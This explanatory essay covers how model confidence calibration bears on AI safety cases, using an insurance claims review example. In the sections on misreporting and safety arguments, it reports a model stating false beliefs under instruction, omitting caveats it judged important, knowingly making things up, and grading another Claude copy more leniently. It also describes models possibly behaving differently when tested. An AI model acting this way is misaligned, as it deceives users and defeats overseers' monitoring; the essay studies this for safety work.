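If reviewers always check the 6,000 least confident decisions, only the ranking of decisions by confidence matters, so raising every confidence by the same amount would not change which ones they see. If they instead check every decision below a fixed cutoff of 90%, the same increase would let more decisions through without review, even though AUROC would stay the same. A safety case therefore needs to measure both calibration and discrimination when the system uses a fixed cutoff, but only discrimination when the number of reviews is fixed.

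### Failures that averages hide

A model's average calibration can improve while the system becomes less safe. In the insurance example, suppose that before training the model's average confidence was 95% on the 4,000 unreviewed decisions, matching its accuracy. On the other 6,000, its average confidence was 50% but its accuracy was 70%. If each group is one bin, ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12.

Suppose that after training, the 9,000 unreviewed decisions average 97% confidence and 88% accuracy, and the other 1,000 are perfectly calibrated. ECE is then 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081, about a third lower than before, even though there are over five times as many unreviewed errors. ECE gives as much weight to underconfidence in decisions that a person will check as to overconfidence in decisions that no one will check. Reporting the error rate above the cutoff would reveal the increase in unreviewed errors.

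Calibration can also be much worse on unfamiliar inputs. The RLCR model described earlier was much better calibrated on its training task than on other tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that a lack of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Testing on unfamiliar inputs helps, but developers can't test every kind of input that a widely used model will receive.

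Very rare failures are even harder to detect. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that standard calibration measures won't detect actions that advanced models take with very low probability. Suppose an agent takes a destructive action once in 100,000 decisions. A test of 10,000 decisions would have about a 10% chance of including the action at all, and a single occurrence would change ECE by at most 0.0001. If the agent made a million decisions a day, it would take the action about ten times a day.

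Showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent trials without an error, and showing that it is below 1 in 10 million takes about 30 million. Calibration tests are therefore useful evidence about common errors, but a safety case about rare disasters has to rely mainly on other evidence, such as limits on what the system can do.

### Could a model misreport its confidence?

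Verbalized confidence is text, so a model can output a number that doesn't match other signs of its uncertainty. Some evidence suggests that current models misstate their beliefs in similar ways. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on 904 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that measures whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. Mythos 5.1 contradicted itself more often than other recent Claude models, mostly when the developer instructed it to make a false claim that it judged fairly harmless, such as that the moon landing was faked. Such instructions could presumably change a model's stated confidence too.

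Anthropic also examined the internal activations of an early version of the model, mostly in conversations that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged as concerning. In some, the activations suggested that the model represented a caveat as important but left it out of its response. In others, they suggested that the model had made something up and represented it internally as made up. Because the conversations were selected, they don't show how common the behavior is. The method's explanations of activations may also be wrong.

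A model that states its confidence accurately in tests but inaccurately in use is a greater danger for a safety case. Models that recognize tests might be able to do this, and ordinary calibration tests would not reveal it. Comparing stated confidence with token probabilities or an internal probe could help detect it, although either measure could be inaccurate.

Checking a random sample of unreviewed decisions after release is more dependable, because it doesn't rely on the model's honesty. In the insurance example, a sample of 300 would contain about 15 errors before training and 36 afterward, a difference much larger than expected by chance. The company could then leave fewer decisions unreviewed until it found the cause. Sampling works less well for errors that are rare or that the person checking can't recognize.

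### Safety arguments that don't use the model's confidence

Barrett and colleagues distinguish three kinds of safety argument. An inability argument is that a system can't cause serious harm. A control argument is that safeguards will prevent the serious harm a system could otherwise cause. A trustworthiness argument is that the system won't cause harm even though it could.

Calibration has little direct bearing on an inability argument. If a model can't help anyone carry out a serious cyberattack, it makes no difference whether the model is 60% or 95% confident in its advice. Overconfidence could even make bad advice less useful to an attacker. Requiring calibration results here would add work without strengthening the conclusion.

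Even so, an inability argument may depend indirectly on a model's judgments, because developers often use one model to grade another's behavior. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that a miscalibrated grader can bias the results. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded bad behavior slightly more leniently, by about 0.1 points out of 10, when told that another copy of Claude was responsible. This finding shows why evaluators should check a grading model before relying on it, although it measures a small bias in ratings, not calibration. The grader's calibration also matters if people review only the cases in which it is unsure.

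Only some control arguments depend on calibration. Disconnecting a model from the internet works the same way however confident the model is. But a monitor that alerts staff when it puts the probability of misuse at 80% or higher needs to be well calibrated, because underconfidence could make it miss attacks and overconfidence could overwhelm staff with false alarms. Buhl and colleagues' sketch includes an AI assistant that flags suspected misuse to staff, and that assistant's calibration may matter more than the main model's.

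Arguments that a model is trustworthy can depend more directly on its probabilities. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) bases a safety argument on training an AI to make accurate and honest predictions. If people used such a system to judge whether actions were dangerous, those it gave a 1% risk of harm would have to cause harm about 1% of the time. But good calibration alone would not establish that the predictor was honest on the questions where a false answer would do the most harm.

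### When to track calibration and what to record

A safety case needs to track calibration separately only if replacing the model's confidence with random numbers would weaken the safety argument. If so, the case has to include evidence that the confidence is accurate enough for its purpose.

Tracking calibration separately is warranted if confidence determines which decisions people review, when an agent stops to ask for help, when a model abstains, or when a monitor raises an alarm. It is also warranted if a safety case assumes that users will check answers the model is unsure about. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that people tend to trust an answer more when it sounds confident. Nonexperts may be unable to spot a confident error about a drug dose or a court decision.

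For the insurance system, a useful record could look like this.

| Item | What the company would record |
|---|---|
| Signal | The probability of the chosen decision, the exact prompt, and any rescaling |
| Task | A test set of claims like those it receives, with the number of claims and how it judged the answers |
| Metrics | Accuracy, overconfidence gap, ECE, Brier score and AUROC, plus the number of unreviewed decisions and their error rate |
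| Checkpoint | The exact version in use and the versions before and after each stage of training |
| Unfamiliar inputs | The same metrics on types of claim that it did not use for training or rescaling |

The record should include the exact prompt, because Kim and Kang found that wording alone can greatly change measured confidence even when the models' answers are held fixed. It should also include the number of test cases, because small samples can't support a narrow safety margin. If 88% of 500 unreviewed decisions are right, the standard error is about 1.5 points, so the true figure could easily be 90%. With 9,000 decisions, the standard error is about 0.3 points.

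Identifying the checkpoint can be complicated for commercial systems. Most of the tests in Anthropic's card used the final versions of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, but the analysis of internal activations used an early version. When safeguards block Fable 5.1 from continuing a conversation, one of two older models may take over, Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5, depending on the subject. A calibration result for Fable 5.1 would not cover those replies, so a safety case for the whole product would need results for all three models.

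The company should also decide in advance what result would prevent deployment. It might allow at most 300 unreviewed errors per 10,000 decisions, in which case the original model would pass and the trained one would fail. It would repeat the measurements whenever it changed the model, the prompt, the rescaling or the kind of claim the system handles. Between changes, it would keep checking a random sample of unreviewed decisions, because customers' claims can change even when the model does not.
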